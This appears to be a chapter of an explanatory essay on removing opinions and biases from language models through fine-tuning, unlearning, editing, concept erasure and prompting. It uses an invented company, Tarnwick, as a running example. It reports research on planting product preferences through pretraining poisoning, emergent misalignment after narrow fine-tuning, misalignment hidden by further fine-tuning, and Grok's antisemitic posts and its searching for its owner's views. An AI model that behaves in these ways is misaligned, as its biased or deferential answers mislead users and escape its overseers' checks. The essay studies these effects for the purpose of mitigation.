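*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) argues that models are "elastic", meaning that a pretrained model resists being moved from what it learned in pretraining, and a fine-tuned model rebounds towards it, faster the further it has moved. The paper supports this with a theorem that treats a model as a program for compressing its training data. When new data arrives, the model gets worse at compressing each older dataset in inverse proportion to that dataset's size. If the pretraining text is a million times larger than the fine-tuning data, the fine-tuned behaviour should decay about a million times faster than the pretrained behaviour. But the theorem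 assumes that the model learns all its data together, whereas a real model sees the fine-tuning data last, so the paper's experiments are better evidence.

To test resistance, Ji and colleagues saved three copies of a model during supervised fine-tuning. They trained later copies on the answers of earlier ones, and earlier copies on the answers of later ones. The first direction gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, though sometimes only slightly (0.1719 against 0.1721 in the closest case). This is fairly weak evidence of resistance, because training loss also depends on how predictable the text is, and the earlier copies may have written more predictable answers.

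Ji and colleagues' rebound experiment tested the sentiment of film reviews, not sentiment about a particular company or person. They fine-tuned models on 1,000 to 10,000 positive reviews, then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. To test the models, they gave them the first few tokens of an IMDb review to continue and used a classifier to measure how many continuations were positive. The models that had seen the most positive reviews started out the most positive but fell fastest, and they ended up lower than the others. The initial drop was faster in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

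A fall in positivity after training on negative reviews doesn't show that the model was returning to its pretrained state, because such reviews push it towards negativity rather than towards the mixture of opinions on the web. The finding that more positive training led to a worse final result is harder to dismiss. The models were small even for 2024, with at most 7 billion weights.

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) later measured the return toward the pretrained model more directly in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*. They fine-tuned two chat models on 3,000 harmless instructions and compared each result with both the pretrained model and the original chat model. Qwen 2.5 7B ended up closer to its pretrained version after training on examples that called for the largest changes to the weights than after training on examples that called for moderate changes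 (a distance of 0.14 against 0.18, where 0 means identical predictions). It also ended up further from the original chat model (0.25 against 0.17). Attempts to get harmful answers succeeded 18.4% of the time after training on the large-change examples, compared with 5.8% after the moderate ones and 2.1% before any of this training.

Bach and colleagues measured safety rather than opinions, and they found only modest correlations when they checked whether the updates pointed back towards the pretrained weights. Still, the examples that reduced safety tended to be tasks with short answers, such as classification, which conflict with a chat model's tendency to write long answers. A company that fine-tunes a chat model to rate suppliers with a single number would be using this kind of example, so it should repeat the name-swap test afterwards, even if the developer's version passed.

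### Preferences planted in pretraining

It is hard to tell how much of an opinion post-training removes without knowing how strong it was beforehand. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) addressed this by planting opinions in the pretraining data. They pretrained models with about 600 million to 7 billion weights on data that included text favouring one product over a rival, such as one brand of printer over another. They used 50 such pairs and picked the favoured product in each pair at random. The planted text made up 0.1% of the pretraining data.

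The models then went through SFT and DPO on general collections of helpful and harmless answers. Afterwards, the researchers tested them on questions that weren't in the planted text, checking whether a reply favoring the planted product was more probable than one favoring its rival. The models consistently favored the planted products more than models trained without the planted text did.

This experiment is the closest one here to the Tarnwick case, because it concerns commercial products and follows the opinion from pretraining through both stages of post-training. But the planted opinions had some advantages over natural ones. 0.1% of a 100-billion-token collection is 100 million tokens, far more than anyone is likely to write about a small manufacturer. The planted text also resembled the test questions much more closely than an ordinary review would.

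Zhang and colleagues also planted other tendencies, one of which, complying with harmful requests, did not measurably survive post-training. One explanation is that post-training removes only the tendencies its examples are about. Safety training addresses harmful requests directly, while a general collection of polite answers is unlikely to mention printers. The researchers also suggest another explanation, that their models may have been too weak to learn the harmful behaviour properly.

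*Layer of Truth* (Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka, 2026), a more recent study of planted beliefs, continued the pretraining of Qwen 2.5 models on statements about simple facts, such as the capital of France, and varied the share that were false. When half were false, the models preferred the false answer in 27–33% of cases. When 90% or more were false, they preferred it in over 55%. Equal amounts of true and false text therefore left most of the original answers in place. Opinions may be easier to shift than simple facts, since web text usually contains conflicting opinions. But fine-tuning a model on equal numbers of favourable and critical statements about Tarnwick may still not make it neutral.

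### What a model says and what it does

In the name-swap audit, instruction tuning did not change the direction of the models' biases, even though chat models usually decline to state such preferences. Researchers have studied this gap between stated and measured bias most closely for race and gender, where developers have worked hard to shape what models say.

*Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (Weeber, Hinz and colleagues, 2026) summarises the best-known result, published by Hofmann and colleagues in *Nature* in 2024. Language models showed little prejudice when a prompt stated a person's race, but substantial prejudice when the only clue was that the person wrote in African American English. This prejudice was particularly strong in models fine-tuned with human feedback. In 2025, Bai and colleagues reported that models still form biased associations even when they appear unbiased on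 explicit questions.

*Aligned but Blind* (2025) compared the base version of Llama 3 70B with the version that Meta had post-trained. Explicit racial bias fell from 49.6% to 8.13%, but implicit bias rose. In the implicit test, the model had to match the words "black" and "white" with pleasant and unpleasant words, and an unbiased model would match "black" with unpleasant words about half the time. According to the study, the post-trained model tended to treat "black" and "white" as colours, so it didn't apply what it had learned about avoiding racial bias. When the test used racially typical names instead, the post-trained model made the biased match only 38.5% of the time, so the training did work when the model recognised that race was involved.

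Longer training of the same kind may not help. In *Explicit vs. Implicit* (2025), the explicit bias of Llama 3.2 3B fell almost to zero as alignment training continued, while its implicit bias stayed in roughly the same range.

Weeber and colleagues' experiments show that fine-tuning can also overshoot. They asked eleven models and about 2,000 people to judge short descriptions, for example as a landlord deciding whether to invite someone to view a flat. On a five-point scale, the people rated trans women 0.21 points below men who were not trans, while the chat version of Mistral 7B rated them 0.15 points above. This test alone might suggest that the model favoured trans people, but the same models mostly leaned towards the stereotype on a question-answering test about stereotypes. When they continued the openings of Wikipedia articles, they also wrote more toxic text about African Americans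 than about European Americans.

The remaining stereotypes were strongest for traits developers seem to pay less attention to. On the question-answering test, where 0 means no preference, the chat version of Llama 3.1 70B scored 1.6 for race and 32.1 for age. Weeber and colleagues describe the base models as more biased than the chat models on this test, but only Qwen's overall scores show this. Mistral 7B's score rose from 2.2 to 11.9 after post-training. That doesn't necessarily mean post-training created the stereotypes, because a base model that answers almost at random will also score close to zero.

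Fine-tuning may change how a model responds to a company's name without removing its opinion of the company. For example, a developer might train a model to be polite whenever the name Tarnwick appears, but the model might still rate the company poorly when a prompt calls it "the firm behind the 2019 heater recall". Tests for a remaining opinion should therefore include prompts that describe the company without naming it.

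### Training for consistency

Fine-tuning does better when it rewards equal treatment directly. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines how models handle matching requests about opposite political sides, such as criticising socialism and criticising capitalism. A model can answer both without stating any view, yet add caveats to only one.

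The sentiment consistency score measures whether the tone and framing of the two answers match, and the helpfulness consistency score measures whether the model does what each prompt asks. Either score is easy to game on its own. A model that hedges about everything will score well on sentiment consistency without helping anyone, while one that argues whatever it is told to will score well on helpfulness consistency and still use dirtier rhetorical tricks for one side than for the other.

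The training method is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a judge scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Some prompts train only helpfulness. For the rest, the reward is the balance score multiplied by the helpfulness score, which keeps the model from earning reward for balanced answers with no content. Suppose both scores run from 0 to 1. A perfectly balanced answer with no content would get 1 out of a possible 2 if the scores were added, but it gets 0 when they are multiplied.

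Phan and colleagues trained Qwen3 14B on roughly 1,000 prompts. The table compares the trained model with the original and with GPT-5.5. The last row gives results on Anthropic's even-handedness test, whose prompts differ considerably from the training prompts.

| | Original Qwen3 14B | After training | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment consistency | 20.9% | 61.5% | 38.0% |
| Helpfulness consistency | 51.6% | 95.1% | 76.3% |
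| Even-handedness | 82% | 98% | 90% |

These are large improvements for so little training. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the answers during training and GPT-5.5 scored them in the final test, so the gains aren't just a result of fitting one judge's scoring. The effect also spread to a very different task. When the researchers gave the model forced choices that reveal how much it values the lives of different groups, its valuations moved closer to equality for race, religion, political orientation and public figures.

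The training did not remove the model's opinions. Its policy preferences moved somewhat towards the centre but stayed in the same general range. The training mainly changed how evenly the model treats the two sides, which was its purpose, but the judge still found plenty of uneven treatment, with a sentiment consistency of 61.5%. The training also defines balance as the midpoint between a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer, both written by another model, so any slant in those answers becomes part of what counts as balanced. All the topics come from American or Western politics, and all the conversations are a single turn long.

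Phan and colleagues think the method would work beyond politics. It might even be simpler for companies, because the developer wouldn't need to define a midpoint. The developer could put the same safety report under two companies' names and reward the model for giving both the same rating. The developer would have to leave out cases where a company's record is relevant, such as questions about second-hand heaters from 2019, or the model would learn to ignore the recall there too.

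### Removing a refusal

Perplexity, an AI search company, trained the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 further to remove its censorship and released the result as R1 1776. *R1dacted* (2025), an independent study, collected 10,030 prompts that R1 had censored, gave them all to R1 1776, and found none of R1's censorship patterns in the responses.

That result is an almost complete success at getting the model to answer, but it doesn't show whether the answers are accurate. Two judge models rated only about 42% and 38% of the new answers as factually accurate. The answers rated inaccurate might repeat government claims that R1 learned in training, or they might contain ordinary mistakes, and the judges may also have been too strict. The scores alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

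Refusals are also easier to target with fine-tuning than opinions are. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) found that in 96% of refusals by DeepSeek-R1-70B, a smaller model from the same family, the written reasoning stopped as soon as it began. A developer can find such answers automatically and train against them. No similar marker identifies the favourable answers about China's government that Waight and colleagues measured, or a fan rating that is one point too low.

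### When narrow training changes unrelated attitudes

Fine-tuning on one subject can also change a model's behaviour on others. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on code with security holes, and the models began to behave badly on prompts unrelated to code, an effect known as emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) stresses their control experiment, in which presenting the same faulty code as material for a security course largely removed the wider effect. The models had apparently learned about the intent behind the examples as well as how to write bad code.

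Other researchers have produced the effect by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations for extreme sports. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested one model of each kind on 168 prompts outside its training subject. The medical model gave misaligned answers 26.8% of the time, the financial model 34.5% and the sports model 27.3%.

The tendency to become misaligned after narrow fine-tuning seems to come partly from what the model learned earlier. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* identifies a small set of directions in a model's activations that exist before the narrow fine-tuning. Blocking those directions during fine-tuning cut the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to a model without such fine-tuning raised the rate as high as 45.4%. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*,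 Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) could use a model's activations before narrow fine-tuning to predict how well it would behave on particular questions afterwards. Yet better pretraining text gave no meaningful protection. When Tice and colleagues repeated these fine-tuning experiments on their four models, all four became misaligned, including the one pretrained on many stories about well-behaved AI.

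Training a model to be fair to Tarnwick is narrow fine-tuning too. It needn't do any harm, and consistency training shows that narrow training can have good effects beyond its topic. The risk is probably higher if the examples teach the model to contradict what it has learned, for instance by saying that Tarnwick never recalled a heater. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) builds on an earlier finding that fine-tuning on maths problems with invalid solutions made a model more prone to malicious answers. Examples that mention the recall, like the reviews suggested earlier for pretraining, would be safer.

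If the training goes wrong, more fine-tuning may only hide the damage. *Knowingly Wrong* describes experiments in which researchers added harmless data, either during the training or in later fine-tuning. The models then passed general tests but still misbehaved on prompts that resembled the original training examples.

The size of these side effects is uncertain. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that the measured rate of misalignment can change substantially depending on which judge or threshold is used to score the same answers, and that the usual measure doesn't distinguish misalignment from a general loss of ability. It therefore compares each fine-tuned model with the original model and with a control fine-tuned on matching harmless data. A developer could do the same by fine-tuning a second model on as many examples unrelated to companies, then asking both models about other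 manufacturers, politics and safety.

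## Can unlearning or editing erase an opinion?

Fine-tuning teaches a model better answers, but often leaves the old ones recoverable. Unlearning tries to go further and make a model behave as if it had never seen certain data. Model editing tries to change a single association in the weights. Researchers developed both methods mainly for facts, private data and dangerous knowledge, and neither suits opinions well.

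### A model that never saw the data

Unlearning aims to make a model forget part of its training text, called the forget set. Ideally, the result would be indistinguishable from a model trained from scratch on everything else. Researchers often call such retraining the "gold standard" because text that was never in the training data can't have affected the weights.

Retraining a model without the unwanted text guarantees that the text no longer influences it, but this is too expensive to repeat for every removal request. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, describe cheaper methods with the same guarantee, but these work only if the developer planned for removal before training the original model. Most unlearning methods for language models therefore train the finished model further, which doesn't guarantee that the text's influence is gone.

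Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal without mentioning retraining. Suppose a model should forget whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If unlearning works, the weights afterwards should not depend on which year is correct. In symbols,

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where Y is the correct answer, U(θ) is the weights after unlearning, and I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The definition covers only facts that nobody could guess from other knowledge. That excludes "Tarnwick is careless", which a model can infer from the recall.

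### Training a model to forget

Gradient ascent reverses the pretraining objective on the forget set, adjusting the weights to raise −log p for each token instead of lowering it. Since −log p has no upper limit, training keeps raising it long after the model has stopped producing the unwanted text, and this can ruin the model. A common fix, gradient difference, also trains the model normally on a retain set of text it should still predict well.

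Negative preference optimisation (NPO) makes the push fade. For an unwanted answer y to a prompt x, it minimises

(2/c) · log(1 + [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]ᶜ)

Here π₀ gives the probabilities before unlearning, π gives the current ones, R is the ratio π/π₀, and c is a constant. The push on log π has strength 2Rᶜ / (1 + Rᶜ). At the start R is 1, so the strength is 1, the same as in gradient ascent. With c = 1, the strength falls to about 0.18 when the answer is a tenth as likely as before, and to 0.02 when it is a hundredth as likely. *Opt-Out* (2024), which tries to make models forget everything about a chosen entity, found NPO much more stable than gradient ascent.

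Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on the activations instead of the answers. It minimises

‖h(x) − s·u‖² on the forget set + a · ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖² on the retain set

where h(x) is the model's activations at a chosen layer, h₀(x) is what they were before unlearning, u is a random direction, and s and a are constants. The first term scrambles the model's internal picture of the forget text, and the second keeps everything else as it was.

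### Tarnwick's forget set

A developer who wanted to apply NPO to Tarnwick would probably start with the hostile forum posts. In the invented counts, "careless" follows "Tarnwick is" 60% of the time in those posts. Suppose the model gives "careless" a probability of only 15% after the names of other heater makers that recalled a product, and the developer wants the same for Tarnwick. When the probability has fallen from 60% to 15%, R is 0.25 and the push is still 2 × 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.4. The objective keeps pushing the probability down because it is lowest when "careless" has a probability of zero, so the developer has to choose when to stop by deciding how careless Tarnwick ought to seem.

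The model also has to keep the facts, so the retain set should include the date of the recall, the thermostat fault and the refund instructions. But the same words then appear in both the forget set and the retain set, and training pushes the model's responses to them in conflicting directions. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes a related failure in which words from the forget set become triggers that worsen the model's answers even to harmless questions. If "Tarnwick" became such a trigger, a shopper asking about a second-hand heater from 2019 might get a garbled warning.

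Even a perfect method would need the right forget set, and the opinion isn't confined to any list of documents. As with filtering, removing the hostile posts leaves the recall in place. Bogen and colleagues make the same point about Spider-Man. Removing every copyrighted picture of him leaves photographs of people in costume, while removing spiders, comic books and the colours red and blue would destroy far more than intended. They also cite CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on openly licensed pictures, which can still draw something very like Mickey Mouse, apparently from people's own photographs of him.

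One way to avoid choosing among documents is to make the model forget Tarnwick entirely, as *Opt-Out* does with its chosen entities. The model would then forget the recall too, and might judge Tarnwick from its name alone.

### Editing a single association

Model editing needs no forget set. The developer writes down one association and its replacement. The best-known method, ROME, treats part of each layer as a lookup table in which a matrix W turns a key k, which identifies the subject, into a value Wk, which holds information about it. ROME first locates a layer that matters for the fact. It then changes W so that the subject's key k* produces a new value v*. Leaving out a correction that protects common keys, the update is

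W′ = W + (v* − Wk*) k*ᵀ / (k* · k*)

Multiplying W′ by k* gives exactly v*. For any other key k, the output changes by (v* − Wk*) multiplied by (k* · k) / (k* · k*). This is almost the whole change if k is nearly identical to k*, and zero if k is at right angles to it. ROME takes the key from the end of the subject's name, so different questions about the same person have similar keys.

In *Can Factual Opinions Be Edited (Manipulated) in Large Language Models?* (2026), Cao, Yin and colleagues found side effects that fit this pattern. They changed the political positions that two models attribute to 261 American public figures, to see how easily someone could spread false claims this way. They scored answers from 0 to 2, where 0 means the model didn't state the intended position and 2 means it did so with consistent evidence. After a ROME edit to one of a figure's positions, Llama 3.1 8B's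 score on that figure's other, true positions fell from 1.73 to 0.08. Its score on other figures' positions on the same issue fell less, from 1.74 to 0.75. Editing a model's view that Tarnwick is careless might therefore damage the facts it learned about Tarnwick's recall.

ROME changed the model's answers to multiple-choice questions 94.5% of the time. When the questions asked the model to review the evidence briefly before choosing, the success rate fell to 33.0%. The second test was also stricter, because the review had to support the edited position, but the models' longer answers show the same problem. After an edit, Mistral 7B stated that Kamala Harris supports an absolute right to own guns, then called this misleading and described her work on gun control, because the edit had changed the conclusion but left the evidence for the old one.

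These positions are matters of record, not the model's own judgements, and the edits made them false. Tarnwick's record is more ambiguous, so a model that reviews it might reach either opinion. But a developer who deliberately keeps the model's knowledge of the recall also keeps the main evidence for "careless", and a model that reasons before it answers may well reach that conclusion again.

In *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale*, Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2022) tested methods for editing the opinions a model expresses. They used an early BlenderBot with 90 million weights and instructions such as "Topic: vaccines, Sentiment: positive". They scored responses from 0 to 1 for expressing the right sentiment and staying on topic. Two methods that edit the weights scored 0.494 and 0.502, no better than chance. Their own method, SERAC, scored 0.991.

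SERAC leaves the original weights unchanged and stores the instructions in a separate memory. A classifier checks whether each new message falls under one of these instructions, and if so, a second small model writes the answer. This suppresses the opinion rather than erasing it, and it works only if the classifier recognises every relevant message. The opinion test used direct questions such as "What do you think of bananas?" In a separate test on facts, the classifier recognised 98.5% of the easy questions that an edit should affect, but only 85.5% of the harder ones, such as those whose answers follow logically from the edit. A request to rate a Tarnwick safety report would be harder still to recognise.

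### Erasing a direction

Linear concept erasure removes a property from a model's activations. The developer collects activations from two labelled groups of texts, say hostile and friendly ones about Tarnwick, and changes them so that both groups have the same average. LEACE, a method published in 2023, does this with the smallest possible average change. When the activations vary equally in every direction, it amounts to

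x′ = x − [(x − m) · d] d

where x is a text's activations, m is the average over all texts, and d is the direction, scaled to length 1, from one group's average to the other's.

Once hostile and friendly texts have the same average activations, a linear classifier (one that adds up weighted activations) provably can't do better than always giving the same guess. Suppose hostile texts are evenly split between −1 and +1 on some measure, and friendly texts always have 0. Both groups average 0, so a linear classifier gains nothing from the measure, but squaring the values separates the groups perfectly. The later layers of a language model aren't linear, so they could still use the difference.

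The guarantee also depends on the labels. If hostile texts mention the recall more often than friendly ones, the difference between the averages partly represents the recall, and erasing that difference makes information about the recall harder for the model to use. Pairing hostile and friendly texts about the same event would reduce this problem, but the model could still recompute the opinion at a later layer.

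### Is the information gone?

Deeb and Roger tested whether unlearning erases information or only suppresses it. They used sets of facts where knowing some doesn't help in guessing the others, such as the years of twentieth-century events. They made Llama 3 8B unlearn a whole set, retrained it on 628 of the facts, and tested it on 157 others. If unlearning had erased the information, retraining on some facts shouldn't have brought back the rest.

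Researchers tried unlearning with gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers, then retrained the models. For facts learned in pretraining, these models reached at least 88% of the accuracy of the original model given the same retraining. Much stronger unlearning often didn't prevent this recovery, even though it badly damaged the model's other abilities.

But for invented birthdays that the researchers had first taught the model by fine-tuning, recovery was under 35% with gradient difference and with training on wrong answers, though still high with RMU. This was only one dataset, but it suggests that removing an opinion planted by fine-tuning is too easy a test, because an opinion learned from web text may be much harder to remove.

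Deeb and Roger's test would need changing for opinions, because opinions of some companies help predict opinions of others. A developer could unlearn a model's opinions of 100 companies, retrain it on the original opinions of 80, and test it on the other 20. But retraining on angry comments about 80 companies' recalls could teach the model to write angrily about another company's recall, even if nothing about that company's reputation had survived the unlearning. To measure this effect, the developer would need to give the same retraining to a second model that had never held those opinions.

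Later studies have found the same weakness. In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), NPO reduced a model's accuracy on a test of hazardous biology to 26%, about the same as guessing. Three passes of retraining raised it to 51%, and retraining on 60 examples raised it to 63%. With the paper's own addition to NPO, 60 examples raised it to only 36%. The retraining examples came from the forget set, so some of the gain may be new learning. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) used Deeb and Roger's stricter test and also found that a new method reduced recovery, even compared with an older method that left the same accuracy before retraining.

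How much forgotten material a model recovers after retraining can be misleading if unlearning has damaged the whole model. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) describes a model whose accuracy on the forgotten material rose by 17 percentage points after retraining. Its accuracy on general questions also rose, from 26% to 55%, so the retraining had partly repaired a broken model. Other broken models recovered almost nothing, which could be mistaken for successful erasure. Among models that still worked, recovery tended to be greatest in those that had seemed to forget the most.

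Unlearned information can return without any retraining. Many people who run open-weight models quantise them, which means rounding the weights so that they take up less memory. If unlearning changes a weight from 0.52 to 0.49, rounding to the nearest tenth turns both values into 0.5 and erases the change. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) found that quantising could restore supposedly forgotten knowledge. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) explains that unlearning methods keep their changes small to protect the model's other abilities, and that this makes the changes vulnerable to rounding. It also tests a simpler way to recover information, in which the software picks words at random according to their probabilities instead of always taking the most likely one. A developer who checks only the most likely answer about Tarnwick could miss an opinion that appears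 in one reply out of twenty.

### Same answers, different weights

These methods only roughly imitate a model that never saw the data, but even a nearly perfect imitation may not erase what a model learned. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) pretrained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the first to copy the second until their predictions were almost identical. When they trained both on Korean, the first relearned it much faster than the second learned it.

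A new model with random weights, trained to copy the same predictions, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. Training a new model to copy another's outputs, called distillation, therefore transferred little of the hidden ability. Distillation also worked when the outputs came from a model that had only gone through ordinary unlearning.

Distilling into fresh weights takes about as much compute as training a new model, so Lee and colleagues developed a compromise called UNDO. It mixes random noise into the unlearned model's weights, then trains the noisy copy to reproduce the unlearned model's outputs. More noise makes the result more robust, but the copy then takes more compute to retrain. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the robustness of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60–80% of the compute.

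Lee and colleagues tested unlearning on Korean, arithmetic and hazardous knowledge. If their finding holds for opinions, a model could pass every name-swap test and still return to its old view of Tarnwick after light retraining. Distillation could help prevent this, but it copies whatever the first model still does, so if that model rates Tarnwick's fan too low, the new one probably will too.

### Unlearning stereotypes

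The most direct attempts to unlearn a judgement concern social groups. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* that the aim is to make a word equally likely whichever group the text mentions, not to cut the word's link with a group. Their method, BiasUnlearn, applies NPO to stereotyped sentences and trains the model normally on versions with the stereotype reversed. A penalty keeps the model's predictions on unrelated text close to the original ones.

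The percentages show how often each model preferred a stereotyped sentence to its opposite, so 50% means no overall preference. The last column shows the change in a separate score, out of 100, for preferring meaningful sentences to irrelevant ones.

| Model | Before | After | Change in language score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 62.7% | 50.8% | −0.2 |
| GPT-2 large | 64.3% | 50.6% | −0.3 |
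| Mistral 7B | 65.2% | 49.9% | −1.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 67.7% | 51.7% | −0.4 |

A rival method based on model editing took Llama 3 8B to 45.2%, past the 50% midpoint, and lowered its language score by 26 points. BiasUnlearn avoids overshooting by swapping the forget set and the retain set whenever a type of bias falls below 50%. This works only because 50% is a sensible target for stereotypes, and there is no such obvious target for opinions about companies with different safety records.

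The improvement carried over to a second set of sentence pairs, where Llama 3 8B's preference for religious stereotypes fell from 74.3% to 52.4%. However, a model can score 50% without being neutral, by strongly favouring the stereotype in half the pairs and the opposite in the rest. The main experiments show a large change in the models' preferences, but they don't show erasure because they don't test whether the stereotypes return after retraining or quantisation.

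Liu and colleagues also added the weight changes learned on the base version of Llama 3 8B to its chat version, and the chat version's score fell from 66.0% to 50.8%. This is good evidence that the stereotypes in both versions depend on much the same weights, as one would expect if the stereotypes came from pretraining. The researchers also predict that any chat model built from an unbiased base model will be essentially unbiased, but they didn't test this by fine-tuning a corrected base model, and post-training can add new opinions.

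Other studies have tried to unlearn positive or negative sentiment in general. *Quark* (2022) trained GPT-2 to avoid one or the other when continuing a text. It worked better than the methods it was compared with and kept the writing fluent. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) used a variant of RMU that pushes activations along a sentiment direction instead of a random one. Pushing them towards positive sentiment made the model label many negative film reviews as positive. A supplier-rating model treated this way might overlook real complaints about Tarnwick or any other supplier.

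None of these studies tested whether a model's own opinion of a named company or living person can be recovered after it is removed from the weights. Mitchell and colleagues come closest, since most of their topics were entities from a question-answering dataset and probably included people and companies. But they don't report separate results for those, and the method that worked didn't change the model's weights. Any estimate of how well unlearning would work on Tarnwick is therefore a guess based on results for facts and stereotypes.

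### Is erasure the right goal?

Bogen and colleagues doubt that better methods would solve the problem. They argue that removing data from a model's training is different from suppressing content in its outputs, and that neither can replace the other. A model that never saw a patient's records can still infer the patient's likely illness from a few details in the prompt and what it learned about similar patients. Similarly, a model retrained without any text about Tarnwick could call the company careless as soon as a user mentioned the recall. On this view, removal falls short because it works only on particular documents, while an opinion is a pattern across many.

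A developer might be able to define the target by behaviour. Lee and colleagues do this for abilities, using examples of what the model should and shouldn't be able to do, which needn't match any particular training documents. Liu and colleagues do something similar for stereotypes with their condition of equal probabilities. Deeb and Roger also concede that safety may not require removing information that is hard enough to access. They prefer removal partly because this difficulty is hard to measure and earlier estimates have been too optimistic.

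Defining the target by behaviour makes the goal testable but gives up the original idea of unlearning. Bogen and colleagues say such methods have more in common with training a model to follow its developer's wishes than with unlearning, and they accept that suppression is sometimes enough. For Tarnwick, defining the target by behaviour means returning to consistency training.

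## What can be done at inference?

A company that builds on someone else's model usually can't change its weights, and even the developer may want a fix within hours. Both can instead intervene while the model is in use, by giving it instructions, altering its activations, blocking some of its answers, or hiding names from it. These methods suppress an opinion without erasing it. For a narrow task, though, hiding the name comes closer than any kind of retraining to guaranteeing that the opinion won't affect the answer.

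### Instructions before the question

A system prompt works like any other text the model reads, by changing which words are likely to come next. In the invented counts, "careless" follows "Tarnwick is" 60% of the time in forum posts and 2% of the time in news reports. Suppose an instruction to write like a careful reporter makes the model 95% likely to continue in the style of a news report. The probability of "careless" is then

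0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.049

or about 5%, down from 31% with no instruction. Now the user pastes in an angry thread, of a kind that is 76 times as likely to come before a forum post as before a news report. The odds of forum style to news style go from 1:19 to 4:1, and the probability of "careless" rises to 0.2 × 0.02 + 0.8 × 0.60, or about 48%. The instruction is still in the prompt, but the thread has outweighed it.

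Developers train chat models to give system prompts extra weight, so users can't usually override them this easily. The wording of the instruction also matters. "Be neutral" is ambiguous, and the model may treat it as an instruction to refuse. For the fan, a better instruction would be "Rate this product only on the test results below, and ignore anything else you know about the manufacturer."

Instructions of this kind can work. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, Tamkin, Askell and colleagues at Anthropic (2023) asked Claude 2 to make decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan. Adding warnings against discrimination greatly reduced the differences in its decisions between demographic groups. But in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found that such warnings stopped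 working in hiring tasks once the prompt included realistic details, such as a real company's name and a description of its culture. Interview rates then differed by race or gender by up to 12%. A developer who tests a neutrality instruction on short, tidy prompts may therefore overestimate how well it works.

### Grok's changing instructions

The best-documented attempts to adjust a model's opinions by prompting involve Grok, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok answers users in public on X, the social network Musk also owns.

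In February 2025 users discovered an instruction in Grok 3's system prompt to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation", VentureBeat reported. The user who posted the screenshots also got Grok to insult both men crudely despite the instruction. Igor Babuschkin, a cofounder of xAI, blamed an employee who had made the change without asking, and xAI removed it. When Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, asked Grok whether Musk amplifies disinformation, it answered that he does. The instruction had restricted which sources Grok could use, but Grok was still willing to make the judgement afterwards.

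*Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that in May, Grok started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about baseball, animals and taxes. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt and promised to publish its prompts from then on. A system prompt precedes every conversation, so an instruction about one subject can affect replies about any other. A badly worded instruction to be fair to Tarnwick could make a model defend Tarnwick in response to an unrelated question, such as one about bread.

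After Musk complained that Grok was "parroting legacy media", xAI told it over the 4 July weekend to assume that media viewpoints are biased and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". The worst episode came on 8 July, when Grok praised Hitler in public replies and called itself "MechaHitler".

xAI attributed the posts to old instructions, although many observers blamed the new ones. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the company's explanation that an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July had accidentally restored some old instructions for 16 hours. xAI's staff experimented with the prompt and traced the posts to three of them. One praised bluntness towards "people who are politically correct", another asked Grok to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third asked it to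 reply like a human and be engaging. Grok had therefore matched whatever hostility was already in the thread, much as the angry thread outweighs the instruction in the Tarnwick example.

The timing fits, since sixteen hours after 11 p.m. Pacific is 6 p.m. in New York, about when Grok's account began to disown the posts. But the instructions from the holiday weekend may still have contributed by making the old ones more dangerous, and nobody outside xAI could repeat its experiments.

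Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'* points out that training data wouldn't explain why Grok changed so much after a single update. Training data probably still played a part, because none of the three instructions mentions Hitler or Jews, so Grok must have got its antisemitic phrases from the thread or from its training.

### Searching for the owner's opinion

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July, and users soon noticed that it looked up Musk's opinions before giving its own. When someone asked for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine, it searched X for Musk's posts on the subject. Its system prompt contained no instruction to do this. In fact, it told Grok to look for sources representing all sides, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025). Simon Willison, a programmer who reproduced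 the behaviour, thought the likeliest explanation was that Grok knew that xAI had built it and that Musk owned xAI. The searches also depended on wording. When users asked whom "one" should support instead of whom "you" support, Grok gave a longer answer with a wider range of sources.

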